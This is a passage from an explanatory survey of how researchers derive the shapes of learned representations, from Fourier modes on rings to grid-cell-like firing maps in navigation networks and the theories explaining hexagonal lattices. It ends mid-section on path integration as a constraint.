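# Predicting the geometry of representations in trained neural networks

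## What would it mean to predict the shape of a representation?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections on examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers. These patterns of activity are called representations, and they encode information such as a position, a quantity or a word. In trained networks, the representations of related items often form regular shapes. For instance, some units in navigation networks become active at locations that form a hexagonal grid, and language models place the months of the year on a circle. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and physics have tried to derive such shapes mathematically from the task, the data and the training process. Some derivations give only a shape's general form while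 others give its exact proportions, and many came after someone had already observed the shape.

### From an input to a vector

The simplest network has one layer of hidden units between input and output. The input is a list of numbers x. Each hidden unit multiplies every number in x by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice of σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The activities of all the hidden units make up a vector h = σ(Wx + b), where W holds the incoming weights and b the biases. A network with 200 hidden units therefore represents each input as 200 numbers. The output is another weighted sum, Ah, where A holds the readout weights. Large networks stack many layers, and each layer has its own representation.

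If we feed in a batch of inputs and write their vectors side by side as columns, we get a table H. Each column holds the response of all units to one input, and each row holds the activity of one unit across all inputs. The circle of months describes the distances between twelve columns, while a hexagonal grid describes where the unit in a single row is active.

Training changes the weights and biases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what determines the outcome: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves all parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

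new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here the learning rate η sets the step size. We can inspect all of this, including every weight, whereas neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Simon and colleagues argue that complexity, rather than opacity, is the obstacle to a theory.

Training can succeed and still leave the hidden vectors almost where they began. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the experimenters scaled the output by 0.1, the incoming weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they scaled it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. In the lazy regime the geometry is essentially that of the random starting point, so a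 theory of learned shapes has to describe the rich regime.

### From vectors to a shape

A vector of n activities is a point in a space with n dimensions, and a set of vectors is a cloud of points. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) describe how the point moves along a curve when one property of the input varies smoothly, or over a sheet when several do. Such a curve or sheet is called a manifold. In their simplest example, two neurons each have a sine-shaped response to the orientation of an edge. As the edge turns, the point traces a circle if the two responses are a quarter of a cycle apart, and an ellipse if they are further apart.

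The representational geometry is the set of pairwise distances among the points. It stays the same if one renumbers the units or rotates all the points together, so researchers can use it to compare two networks, or a network and a brain, whose units do not correspond one to one. However, Kriegeskorte and Wei stress that quite different sets of single-neuron responses can give the same geometry.

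An equivalent and often handier summary is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries; it is large when both are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular. If G(i, j) is the inner product of vectors i and j, then

squared distance between i and j = G(i, i) + G(j, j) − 2 G(i, j)

so the inner products fix every distance, and the angles as well.

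A cloud of points in 200 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers plot it along its principal components. The first is the direction in which the points spread most around their average, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers can compute the points' coordinates along these components from the Gram matrix of the centred vectors (the vectors minus their average). An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector of the centred Gram matrix has one entry per item, and multiplying that entry by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the item's coordinate along one principal component.

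Sometimes a prediction doesn't need exact distances. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) separates a representation's geometry from its topology, which a graph of neighbours captures. Stretching or denting a loop changes the distances between its points but leaves it a loop, so a theory can correctly predict that a representation forms a loop and still get the distances wrong.

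### The task alone does not fix the shape

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that the task a network performs does not determine its internal geometry. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions in two families, and the Gram matrices of solutions from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. The two families compute different functions away from the four training inputs, but larger networks can differ in geometry even when they compute exactly the same function on every possible input.

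Adding a hidden unit with a readout weight of zero leaves a network's output unchanged, but the unit's activity enters every inner product. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit and halving its readout weights also preserves the output, but quadruples that unit's contribution to the Gram matrix. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of such changes can be reduced to adding, duplicating and scaling features, and that networks with more spare units allow more of these changes.

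Predicting a shape therefore requires knowing both the task and a rule that selects one solution among many. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest parameters (the minimum norm) makes the geometry unique, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Training can approximate this choice. Simon and colleagues note that with a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the weights and unlimited training time, a network first minimises the loss and then shrinks its parameters as far as it can without raising the loss. Real training runs stop well short of that limit, and the proofs by Theiss and colleagues cover only networks with one hidden layer.

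### Four items on a ring

One mathematical result recurs throughout the subject. Suppose a theory gives the inner products among items that lie on a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the inner product of two items depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. This property is called translation symmetry, because shifting every item by one place leaves the table of inner products unchanged. The eigenvectors of the table are then Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the ring.

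To see why, take a wave and multiply it by the table. Each value of the wave gives way to a weighted sum of the values around it, with the same weights everywhere on the ring. The result is a sum of shifted copies of one wave, which is again a wave of the same frequency. Since the weights are the same to the left and to the right, the wave does not move along the ring. Only its height changes, and the factor by which it changes is the eigenvalue. For n items, with s(d) the similarity at d steps, the wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue

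λ(k) = s(0) + s(1) cos(2πk/n) + s(2) cos(4πk/n) + … , up to d = n − 1

Suppose North, East, South and West each have a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.5 to each of their two neighbours and 0 to the opposite point.

| Wave | North | East | South | West | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cosine, one cycle | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 0 | 1 |
| Sine, one cycle | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 1 |
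| Alternating, two cycles (k = 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 2, 1, 0 and 1. On four points, a wave with three cycles is the same as the one-cycle wave run backwards, so k = 1 and k = 3 together make up the sine and cosine pair.

Multiplying each wave by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the items' coordinates. The constant wave gives all four items the coordinate 0.707, and the alternating wave gives them all 0. Along the cosine and the sine, North lies at (0.707, 0), East at (0, 0.707), South at (−0.707, 0) and West at (0, −0.707), so the four items lie on a circle. These coordinates reproduce the original inner products. North with itself gives 0.5 from the constant coordinate and 0.5 from the cosine, which makes 1; North with East gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5; and North with South gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Principal components measure spread around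 the average, so they leave out the constant coordinate, and a plot of them shows the circle.

If the similarity of neighbours changes to 0.25, the waves stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. The alternating wave now has a nonzero eigenvalue. It raises North and South and lowers East and West, so the ring bends into a saddle shape. Symmetry determines which waves occur, but the size of each wave depends on the actual similarities. Some similarity tables are impossible. If neighbours had a similarity of 0.6, the alternating wave would have an eigenvalue of −0.2, and the inner products of real vectors can't produce a negative eigenvalue.

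*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for word vectors, where the similarities come from how often words appear near one another.

A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ring or a sphere. Its irreducible representations, or irreps, are the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same way the moves combine. "Representation" here is a mathematical term unrelated to neural activity. For a ring, the irreps are the Fourier modes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves that when the statistics of a family of words stay the same under every move of a group, the word vectors consist of entries of that group's irreps. This extends the argument to musical chords and to stars on the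 celestial sphere.

### How much a prediction fixes

The weakest useful prediction specifies only a kind of shape, such as a loop or a lattice. In the compass example, we can predict a loop just from the assumption that each direction's representation is similar to its neighbours' and unlike that of the opposite direction. A straight line or four separate clumps would refute this prediction. But many theories predict loops, so finding one does little to show which theory is correct.

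A formula with fitted constants predicts more. Suppose neighbours have an unknown similarity c and opposite points still have similarity 0. The eigenvalues are then 1 + 2c, 1, 1 − 2c and 1, and a researcher can look at the network's vectors and pick the c that reproduces the buckling. The rest of the geometry has to agree with that same c, which tests the formula, though each further constant weakens the test. Karkada and colleagues did something similar in their model of the map of the United States. They made the similarity of two states fall off exponentially with distance and chose the curve's two constants by eye. They report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on this choice, so the agreement supports the predicted kind of shape but gives little evidence for the values of the constants.

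The strongest prediction is a formula whose constants come from the data before anyone examines the network. If c comes from counting words in the training text, it can't be adjusted afterwards to fit the vectors. Karkada and colleagues make such predictions for the vectors of months and years, with constants estimated from word counts in Wikipedia, and Storan and colleagues compute the radii of their circles from measured counts. The formula from Karkada and colleagues gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right but usually misses the absolute scale. They explain this by noting that the word statistics have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and inner products of vectors cannot reproduce the negative ones.

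### Before and after looking

Even a precise formula may be derived after the result is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the older philosophical usage, in which a consequence of a theory is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the author built the theory, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Philosophers dispute this, but accommodation carries a practical risk, because someone who knows the answer can keep changing the assumptions until they produce it, perhaps without noticing.

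Simon and colleagues see room for both "bottom-up" work, which starts from first principles, and "top-down" work, which starts from an observed regularity and looks for its explanation. Most theories of representational shape have started from the observation. A single paper can also mix the two. Other researchers had already found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere when Storan and colleagues derived the sphere from symmetry. But their theory also predicted finer waves on the sphere, which the earlier report had not described, and they found them in the published activity of five of seven models. For chords from Bach's chorales, they used what they already knew about the vectors to make the prediction, leaving out four of the relevant group's nine irreps because they knew "from foresight" that these were weak.

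This problem is easy to fix in artificial networks, because a researcher can change the data or the task, write down what the theory now implies, and then train again.

### Place cells and grid cells

The longest argument over prediction and explanation concerns two kinds of neuron in mammalian brains. A place cell fires when the animal is in one or a few particular spots and is nearly silent elsewhere. In a rat exploring a box, one place cell may fire only near the left wall and another only in the middle. A grid cell fires in many spots, which form a regular lattice over the whole floor, each with six equally distant neighbours. Karkada and colleagues point out that one can read this pattern as the interference of a few Fourier modes, much as crossing ripples on a pond make regularly spaced peaks.

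Both definitions concern the activity of a single cell, which is one row of the table H. Rotating the cloud of vectors mixes the rows and can destroy every hexagon while leaving all the distances unchanged. A theory of distances alone therefore cannot predict grid cells without a further assumption that ties the pattern to individual units.

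## How were grid-like patterns found in trained networks?

Researchers found grid-like patterns in trained networks by plotting where in a room each unit was active, the same method physiologists use on neurons. Hafting and colleagues had used such maps in 2005 to discover grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that sends signals to the hippocampus and its place cells. In 2018 two groups trained networks to track a simulated animal's position and found similar maps.

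### What a model has to match

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) identifies four facts about grid cells that a model should explain.

1. Each grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice of positions.
2. Grid cells form modules. All cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated, and the shifts cover the space evenly.
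3. An animal has several modules, each with its own lattice.
4. Each module has companion cells that fire on its lattice only while the animal faces a particular direction.

The shifted copies would help with path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If a grid cell is active and the animal steps 10 cm north, the cell that should fire next is the one whose lattice is shifted 10 cm north. This holds at every spot where the first cell fires. If the spots were scattered irregularly, the cell that should fire next would differ from spot to spot. Dorrell and Whittington also cite an experiment in which deleting one type of receptor disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and impaired the animals' path integration.

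Earlier modellers had built path-integrating networks by hand, choosing connections that would produce hexagonal patterns. Training the connections instead let researchers see what pattern, if any, would emerge.

### A network that outputs coordinates

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a recurrent network, in which the activity at one moment feeds into the activity at the next. It had 100 units. At each time step it received the animal's speed and direction of movement, and it had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The internal state xᵢ of unit i followed the equation

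τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ uⱼ + (weighted speed and direction) + bᵢ + noise

where uⱼ = tanh(xⱼ) is the activity of unit j, W holds the connections among the units, and τ sets how quickly a state fades. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so activity could be negative.

The loss was the sum of the squared error in position, a penalty on large input and output weights, and a penalty on squared activity, which Cueva and Wei compare to the energy neurons use to fire. They also set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90%, for example), so that the network had to hold its position in memory despite the noise.

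Some units developed regular lattices of firing spots, although nothing in the input was periodic. Square rooms tended to give rectangular lattices, while triangular and hexagonal rooms gave lattices closer to the hexagonal ones seen in animals. Other units fired along one wall, like the border cells of the entorhinal cortex, or in parallel bands. The border units appeared earlier in training than the grid units. Similarly, in young rats, border cells are present about two weeks after birth, whereas grid cells mature at about four weeks.

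When Cueva and Wei removed the noise or the activity penalty, the grids did not form. After training on paths of 500 steps, the network tracked paths at least 10,000 times longer without its error growing, because each contact with a wall corrected some of the accumulated drift. The border units may have helped with this correction.

Training for path integration can produce periodic maps, but these matched biology only loosely. Rats show hexagonal grids even in square rooms, which the networks did not reproduce. Cueva and Wei reply that laboratory rats have probably lived in rooms of various shapes, and they suggest raising rats in a single square room to see whether their grids turn square. The networks' units also showed only a few repeats of the pattern and a single spacing, whereas rodent grid cells form modules with different spacings, each about 1.4 times the one before.

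### A network that outputs place cells

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, gave their network a different readout target, meaning a different encoding of the answer. Instead of two coordinates, it had to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 cells tuned to head direction. For an animal at position x, the target for place cell i was

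cᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − μᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|² / 2σ²)

Here μᵢ is the cell's randomly chosen centre and σ is the width of its firing field. The numerator is a bump around the centre, and the denominator makes the activities of all place cells add up to 1.

The velocity signals entered a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards. Its 128 units fed a layer of 512 linear units, which fed the outputs. During training, Banino and colleagues used dropout, silencing a random half of the linear units at every time step. After a simulated run of 15 seconds in a square room 2.2 metres wide, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

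Many units in the linear layer fired in several spots whose arrangement looked roughly hexagonal. These patterns did not appear without dropout. DeepMind, where most of the team worked, announced that the grid-like representations had "spontaneously emerged". A long dispute followed over whether that description was fair, given the design choices.

### Scoring a hexagon

Researchers usually count grid-like units with the grid score, or gridness, which distinguishes hexagonal maps from other patchy ones. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) describe their version in *Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*.

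First they divided the floor into 32 × 32 squares and averaged the unit's activity in each to get the firing map. Next they slid a copy of the map over the original and computed the correlation between the two at every shift. The result, called an autocorrelogram, has a peak at the centre, where the shift is zero, and further peaks wherever a shift moves firing spots onto other firing spots. For a hexagonal lattice, the six peaks nearest the centre form a hexagon around it.

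They then cut out a ring around the centre, leaving out the central peak, and rotated it against itself. A hexagon matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. If r(a) is the correlation between the ring and a copy turned by the angle a, then

grid score = min[r(60°), r(120°)] − max[r(30°), r(90°), r(150°)]

They repeated this with wider and wider rings and kept the highest score.

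An idealised ring shows how the formula separates patterns. If the values around the ring form a sine wave with n peaks, turning the ring by an angle a gives a correlation of cos(na) with the original.

| Pattern | r(30°) | r(60°) | r(90°) | r(120°) | r(150°) | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal lattice, six peaks | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square lattice, four peaks | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
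| Parallel bands, two peaks | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Real maps have narrower and less even peaks, so even good hexagons score well below 2.

A unit counts as grid-like if its score exceeds a threshold, which Banino and colleagues set using shuffled maps. They cut each unit's map into its firing spots, moved the spots to random places, and computed the score again, 100 times per unit. The threshold was the score that only 5% of the shuffled maps exceeded, which averaged 0.37. By this standard, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) were grid-like. About 26 would have passed if the units had been no more hexagonal than the shuffled maps. When the team retrained the network 100 times from different random starts, 23% of units passed on average.

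Other researchers have set the threshold as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.8, so a percentage of "grid cells" means little without its threshold. For example, Banino and colleagues report the scores of seven units: 1.18, 1.15, 0.83, 0.66, 0.52, 0.17 and −0.05. Five of them pass at 0.3 or 0.37, but only three pass at 0.8. The researchers picked these units to illustrate different types of cell, so the proportions do not apply to the whole layer.

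The spacings of the 129 units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range reported for rodents. In a circular room there were two clusters instead of three. Fourteen of the 129 units were also tuned to head direction. The network seemed to match more of the biology than Cueva and Wei's did, since it had hexagonal grids in a square room, several spacings and some grid units that were also tuned to heading. But the grid score is computed for one unit at a time, so a high score does not show that units with the same spacing also share an orientation and differ only by a shift, as the cells of a biological module do.

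Later work also cast doubt on whether the patterns were hexagonal. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) compared the 25 highest-scoring units of Banino and colleagues with recordings from animals and judged their patterns much less regular. The units scored no higher than smoothed random noise, a stricter baseline than shuffled firing spots. Sorscher and colleagues obtained far more regular hexagons from a simpler recurrent network after they replaced tanh with ReLU, which prevents negative activity.

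### What the grids were said to do

Banino and colleagues tested whether grid-like units help with navigation. Some neuroscientists believe that grid cells let an animal compute the straight line from its current position to a remembered goal, an ability known as vector-based navigation. The team built the trained network into an agent that moved through virtual rooms and earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. A second LSTM, the policy network, chose the agent's movements. It received the linear layer's current activity and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last visit to the goal.

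Banino and colleagues report that this agent scored 289 points per episode on average in an open square room. A comparison agent that instead received the true place-cell activities scored 238. The gaps were wider in mazes of several rooms, especially when doors opened and closed at random during the episode.

| Navigator | Maze without changing doors | Maze with changing doors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the grid network | 346.5 | 284.3 |
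| Agent with place cells | 258.8 | 90.5 |
| Agent with neither | 137.0 | 48.7 |
| Professional human player | 261 | 240.5 |

The human player had only ten practice episodes in each maze, far less training than the agents. Banino and colleagues offer the comparison only as a broad benchmark.

The agent also took shortcuts. In one maze, the shortest route stayed closed throughout training. When it opened, the grid agent took it, while the comparison agents kept to the longer route they had learned. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino interpreted the use of newly opened doors as a sign of vector-based navigation. In another test, the team replaced the stored goal activity with the activity from a random location. The agent went straight to that location and circled there, although there was no goal there.

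These results show that the linear layer as a whole carried a useful code for position, but they are weaker evidence about the grid-like units, which made up only 21.4% of the layer in the open-room agent. The most direct evidence about those units comes from silencing parts of the stored goal activity. The agent scored 126.1 with the most grid-like quarter of the units silenced, 152.5 with a random quarter silenced, and 151.7 when the silenced units had several firing spots but no grid pattern. The grid-like units therefore contributed more than the others, but silencing them gave a score only about 17% lower than silencing random units. Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because they had trained this agent with parts of the goal activity missing, so it had learned to cope with gaps.

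### Similar maps without memory or movement

Grid-like firing maps also appeared in a network that did not integrate paths, which is evidence against path integration as the explanation for the grids. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) trained a network without memory to locate itself from a single 64 × 64 pixel image of a virtual room. The network output its position as the activity of 256 place cells, encoded as in the work of Banino and colleagues. They shuffled the images so the network could not follow a path.

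Li and colleagues also varied the training settings of an LSTM similar to the one Banino and colleagues used, and here too the task alone did not determine the shape of the patterns. Hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which caps the size of each correction to the weights. Four-sided grids began to appear at a higher learning rate and became common when the clipping was also loosened.

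Li and colleagues' evidence for non-spatial tasks is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects and animals). An algorithm first placed the images on a flat map, and the network then had to output each image's location on that map, again as place-cell activity. The network's units fired in separate spots, but they acknowledge that the spots did not form typical hexagonal grids. The task also turned picture recognition into finding a position on a plane, so it provides little evidence that grids arise without a spatial task.

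A further experiment suggested that the grid patterns depend on the readout target. When Li and colleagues placed the simulated place cells in only part of the room, the LSTM still reached a very low loss, but its firing maps showed no apparent grid.

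## Why does theory expect hexagonal grids?

The first derivations of the hexagonal grid start from the place-cell target and solve for the firing maps that best reproduce it. Later derivations use no place cells and start from the distances between positions or from the animal's movements.

### Which waves the target favours

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) modelled grid cells as a single layer of units that receive input from place cells. The network learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both its ends are active together. Such a network approximately computes the principal components of its input. Its units developed square grids, which became hexagonal when Dordek and colleagues ruled out negative values. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) showed in *A unified theory for the origin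 of grid cells* that networks trained to track position contain the same calculation. They extended this theory in 2023.

Let g(x) be the vector of hidden activities when the animal is at position x. The network outputs A g(x), with readout weights A, and the loss is the squared difference between this output and the target place-cell activities, summed over all positions. For any given firing maps, linear regression gives the best A, so the remaining error depends only on the maps. Let S(x, x′) be the inner product of the targets at positions x and x′. Take one unit with firing map m, scaled so that its squared activities add up to 1. If its map is orthogonal to those of the other units, it reduces the error by

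Σ m(x) S(x, x′) m(x′), summed over all pairs of positions

This amount is largest when m is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue. If the place cells all have the same round shape and cover the room evenly, S depends only on the distance between two positions. Its eigenvectors are then waves, as they were for items on a ring, but on a floor they are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes. The eigenvalue of each wave depends on its wavelength but not its direction.

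The shape of the place cells determines which wavelength has the largest eigenvalue. In the simplest case, each target could be a Gaussian bump with a width of σ = 10 cm. Subtracting a broader, shallower bump with σ = 20 cm and the same total volume gives a difference of Gaussians, which has a peak in the middle and a ring of negative values around it. The eigenvalues of three waves, on a common scale, are as follows.

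| Wavelength | Gaussian target | Difference-of-Gaussians target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 65 cm | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 30 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the Gaussian target, longer waves always have larger eigenvalues. The difference of Gaussians instead gives the largest eigenvalue to waves of intermediate length, about 65 cm. A long wave is nearly constant across both Gaussians, so their contributions cancel, while a short wave averages out within each one. The target therefore acts as a bandpass filter, which selects a middle range of frequencies.

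All waves of the best wavelength reduce the error equally, whatever their direction. We can represent each wave by its wavevector, an arrow that points in the wave's direction of travel and whose length is its number of cycles per metre. If we draw these arrows from a single point, the tips for the best waves form a ring. Any mixture of waves from this ring reduces the error by the same amount, so the target determines the spacing of the pattern but not its lattice.

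Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this in a single-layer network like that of Dordek and colleagues, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM like the one Banino and colleagues used. Difference-of-Gaussians targets gave irregular patches of roughly even spacing. Broad Gaussian targets gave square grids, because they favour the longest waves that fit into the room, and in a square room these run parallel to the walls. Combining the difference-of-Gaussians targets with a constraint preventing negative activity produced regular hexagons in all three networks.

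They call their account a theory of pattern formation because of how the maps change during learning. A single map follows the equation

dm/dt = S m − λm

where λ is a constant. Positions with similar targets reinforce each other's activity, positions with opposed targets suppress it, and the waves with the largest eigenvalues grow fastest. With negative activity ruled out, nearly the same equation governs the path-integrating networks that earlier modellers built by hand, with S taking the place of the connections between neurons.

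### Why three waves beat two

Adding a large enough constant to a sum of waves removes its negative values. The constant uses up activity without helping to distinguish positions, so a pattern that needs only a small constant has an advantage.

Two perpendicular waves of height 1 form a square lattice. Their sum is 2 where both peak and −2 where both are at their lowest. Three waves whose directions are 120 degrees apart can all peak at the same point, for a sum of 3, but they can't all reach −1 together. This is because their wavevectors add up to zero, so the phases of two waves at any point determine the phase of the third. Their lowest possible sum is −1.5, where each wave is at −0.5.

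| Pattern | Highest value | Lowest value | Average square | Lift needed at equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Two waves at 90° (square lattice) | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Three waves at 120° (hexagonal lattice) | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| The same three waves upside down | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 2.45 |

The last column divides the depth of each pattern's lowest point by the pattern's root mean square, which puts all the patterns on the same scale of overall variation. The hexagonal lattice needs the least lifting. The same waves turned upside down, with holes instead of peaks at the lattice points, need the most. This explains why theory expects spots of firing on a silent background rather than the reverse.

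Sorscher and colleagues derive the hexagon differently. They add a mild penalty for negative activity and expand it as a series in m, m² and m³. The first two terms don't distinguish between mixtures of waves from the ring. The cubic term depends on the average of m³ over the room. Three waves contribute jointly to this average only if their wavevectors add up to zero. Because the wavevectors have equal length, they must form an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart. The average of m³ is 1.5 for the three waves in the table and 0 for stripes and the square lattice.

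The argument applies to any nonlinearity that responds differently to a map m and to its negative, −m. This includes ReLU but not tanh, because tanh(−m) = −tanh(m). This fits the square lattices that Cueva and Wei found with tanh, although they trained their networks to output a pair of coordinates rather than place cell activity.

The theory does not fully explain grid modules. According to Dorrell and Whittington, non-negative principal components of difference-of-Gaussians place cells form hexagonal maps, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, whereas the maps in a real module share one orientation. The model's maps align only if the network must also integrate paths.

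The theory also doesn't explain the sizes of the modules. In simulations with Gaussian targets and many units, Sorscher and colleagues found spacings that differed by factors of about 1.4, similar to the factors in rodents. But they traced this ratio to the simulated room, a square whose opposite edges were joined. The longest waves that fit into such a room have frequencies in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, and some neighbours in this series differ by a factor of √2. They therefore warn that the match with rodents may be an illusion.

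### Preserving distances

A second family of theories needs no place cells. It requires that equal steps across the floor produce equal changes in the activity vector, whatever the starting point and direction:

|g(x + d) − g(x)| = s |d|, for short steps d

Mathematicians call this conformal isometry. The constant s sets how much activity changes per metre. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells*, trained a model with the loss

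L = average of (|g(x + d) − g(x)| − s|d|)² + λ × average of |g(x + d) − F(g(x), d)|²

The first term penalises distorted distances for steps up to s|d| = 1.25. The second requires a learned function F to compute the next activity vector from the current one and the movement. The weight λ balances the two terms. Xu and colleagues also kept the activity vector at length 1 and set negative activities to zero.

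The distance term selects one wavelength because a single wavelength preserves distances best. Suppose g consists of waves spread evenly over all directions, and let k be a wave's frequency in radians per metre (2π divided by its wavelength). For short steps, the squared distance between g(x + d) and g(x) is about half the average of k² times |d|², so matching s = 10 requires the average of k² to be 200. A mixture of long and short waves could achieve this, for example half at k² = 100 and half at k² = 300. But over longer steps the waves begin to repeat, and the squared distance falls short by an amount proportional to the average of k⁴. That average is 50,000 for the mixture and is smallest, at 40,000, when every wave has k² = 200.

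Dorrell and Whittington reach a similar conclusion about a related loss by Pettersen and colleagues, which gives more weight to nearby pairs of positions. Slow waves hardly change across the distances that the loss weights most, and fast waves represent nearby positions too differently. They conclude that this loss acts as the same bandpass filter as difference-of-Gaussians targets, so the two theories are more similar than their starting points suggest.

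The loss favors a hexagonal lattice because it spreads the shortfall evenly across directions. For a square lattice, a step at angle θ to the axes has a shortfall proportional to cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which is 1 along an axis but 0.5 along a diagonal. For a hexagonal lattice with the same average shortfall, it is 0.75 in every direction. Because the loss squares the errors, spreading them evenly lowers the loss. Errors of 1 and 0.5 have an average square of 0.625, while two errors of 0.75 have an average square of 0.5625. Xu and colleagues prove that the hexagonal lattice is the best in this sense, to fourth order in the step length.

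This proof improves on the same group's earlier attempt in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023). There they argued that preserving distances makes the two shortest periods of the lattice equal in length, and that only square and hexagonal lattices have this property. However, a rhombic lattice whose two shortest periods meet at 75 degrees can also have it.

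In the 2025 experiments, all units counted as grid cells, with an average grid score of 1.70 for a linear F and 1.17 for a nonlinear one. The grid spacing was inversely proportional to s. In a room 1 metre wide, it was 0.82 m for s = 5, 0.41 m for s = 10 and 0.27 m for s = 15. The hexagons disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed the distance term, but remained when they removed the constraint that activity be non-negative, which the pattern-formation theory requires. They also found a nearly linear relation between short distances on the floor and distances in activity among 93 grid cells recorded from one rodent module.

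The distance term doesn't explain all of these results. Pettersen and colleagues optimised their loss without path integration and again obtained hexagonal maps in two groups 30 degrees apart. In Xu and colleagues' model, the alignment probably depends on the second term, which makes the activity vector follow the animal's movements. Their model also had only one module, whose s they chose by hand. They suggest that an animal has several modules because it needs different resolutions, but that explanation assumes that separate modules exist.

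### Why a good map of space would use place cells

Dorrell and Whittington argue that grid cells are not the best way for a limited set of neurons to distinguish places, as one would expect if they were simply an efficient code for position. They cite a proof by Sengupta and colleagues that place cells are the best code under a loss that matches similarity in activity to similarity in position, when activity can't be negative and neurons are plentiful.

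Firing rates can't be negative, so the inner product of two activity vectors can't be negative either. The activity vectors for two places are therefore most distinct when no neuron fires in both places. Place cells achieve this for all places that are far apart, but a grid cell fires in many distant places and makes their activity vectors more alike. All the cells in a module share one lattice, so they respond identically at any two positions one lattice period apart. Rotating or stretching the lattices of individual cells would usually remove this ambiguity and improve the code. An efficient code for position would therefore not have a shared orientation within each module, so the fact that grid cells do is evidence that they do something besides encoding position.

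Place cells require many neurons. If each position needs its own neuron, 10 on-off neurons can mark only 10 positions, whereas combinations of them could mark 1,024. A code of combinations is therefore better when neurons are scarce, provided that the decoder can recognise combinations. But random combinations make path integration hard, for the same reason that irregularly scattered firing spots do.

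### Path integration as a constraint

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned path integration into an equation that any acceptable code must satisfy:

g(x + d) = W(d) g(x), for every position x

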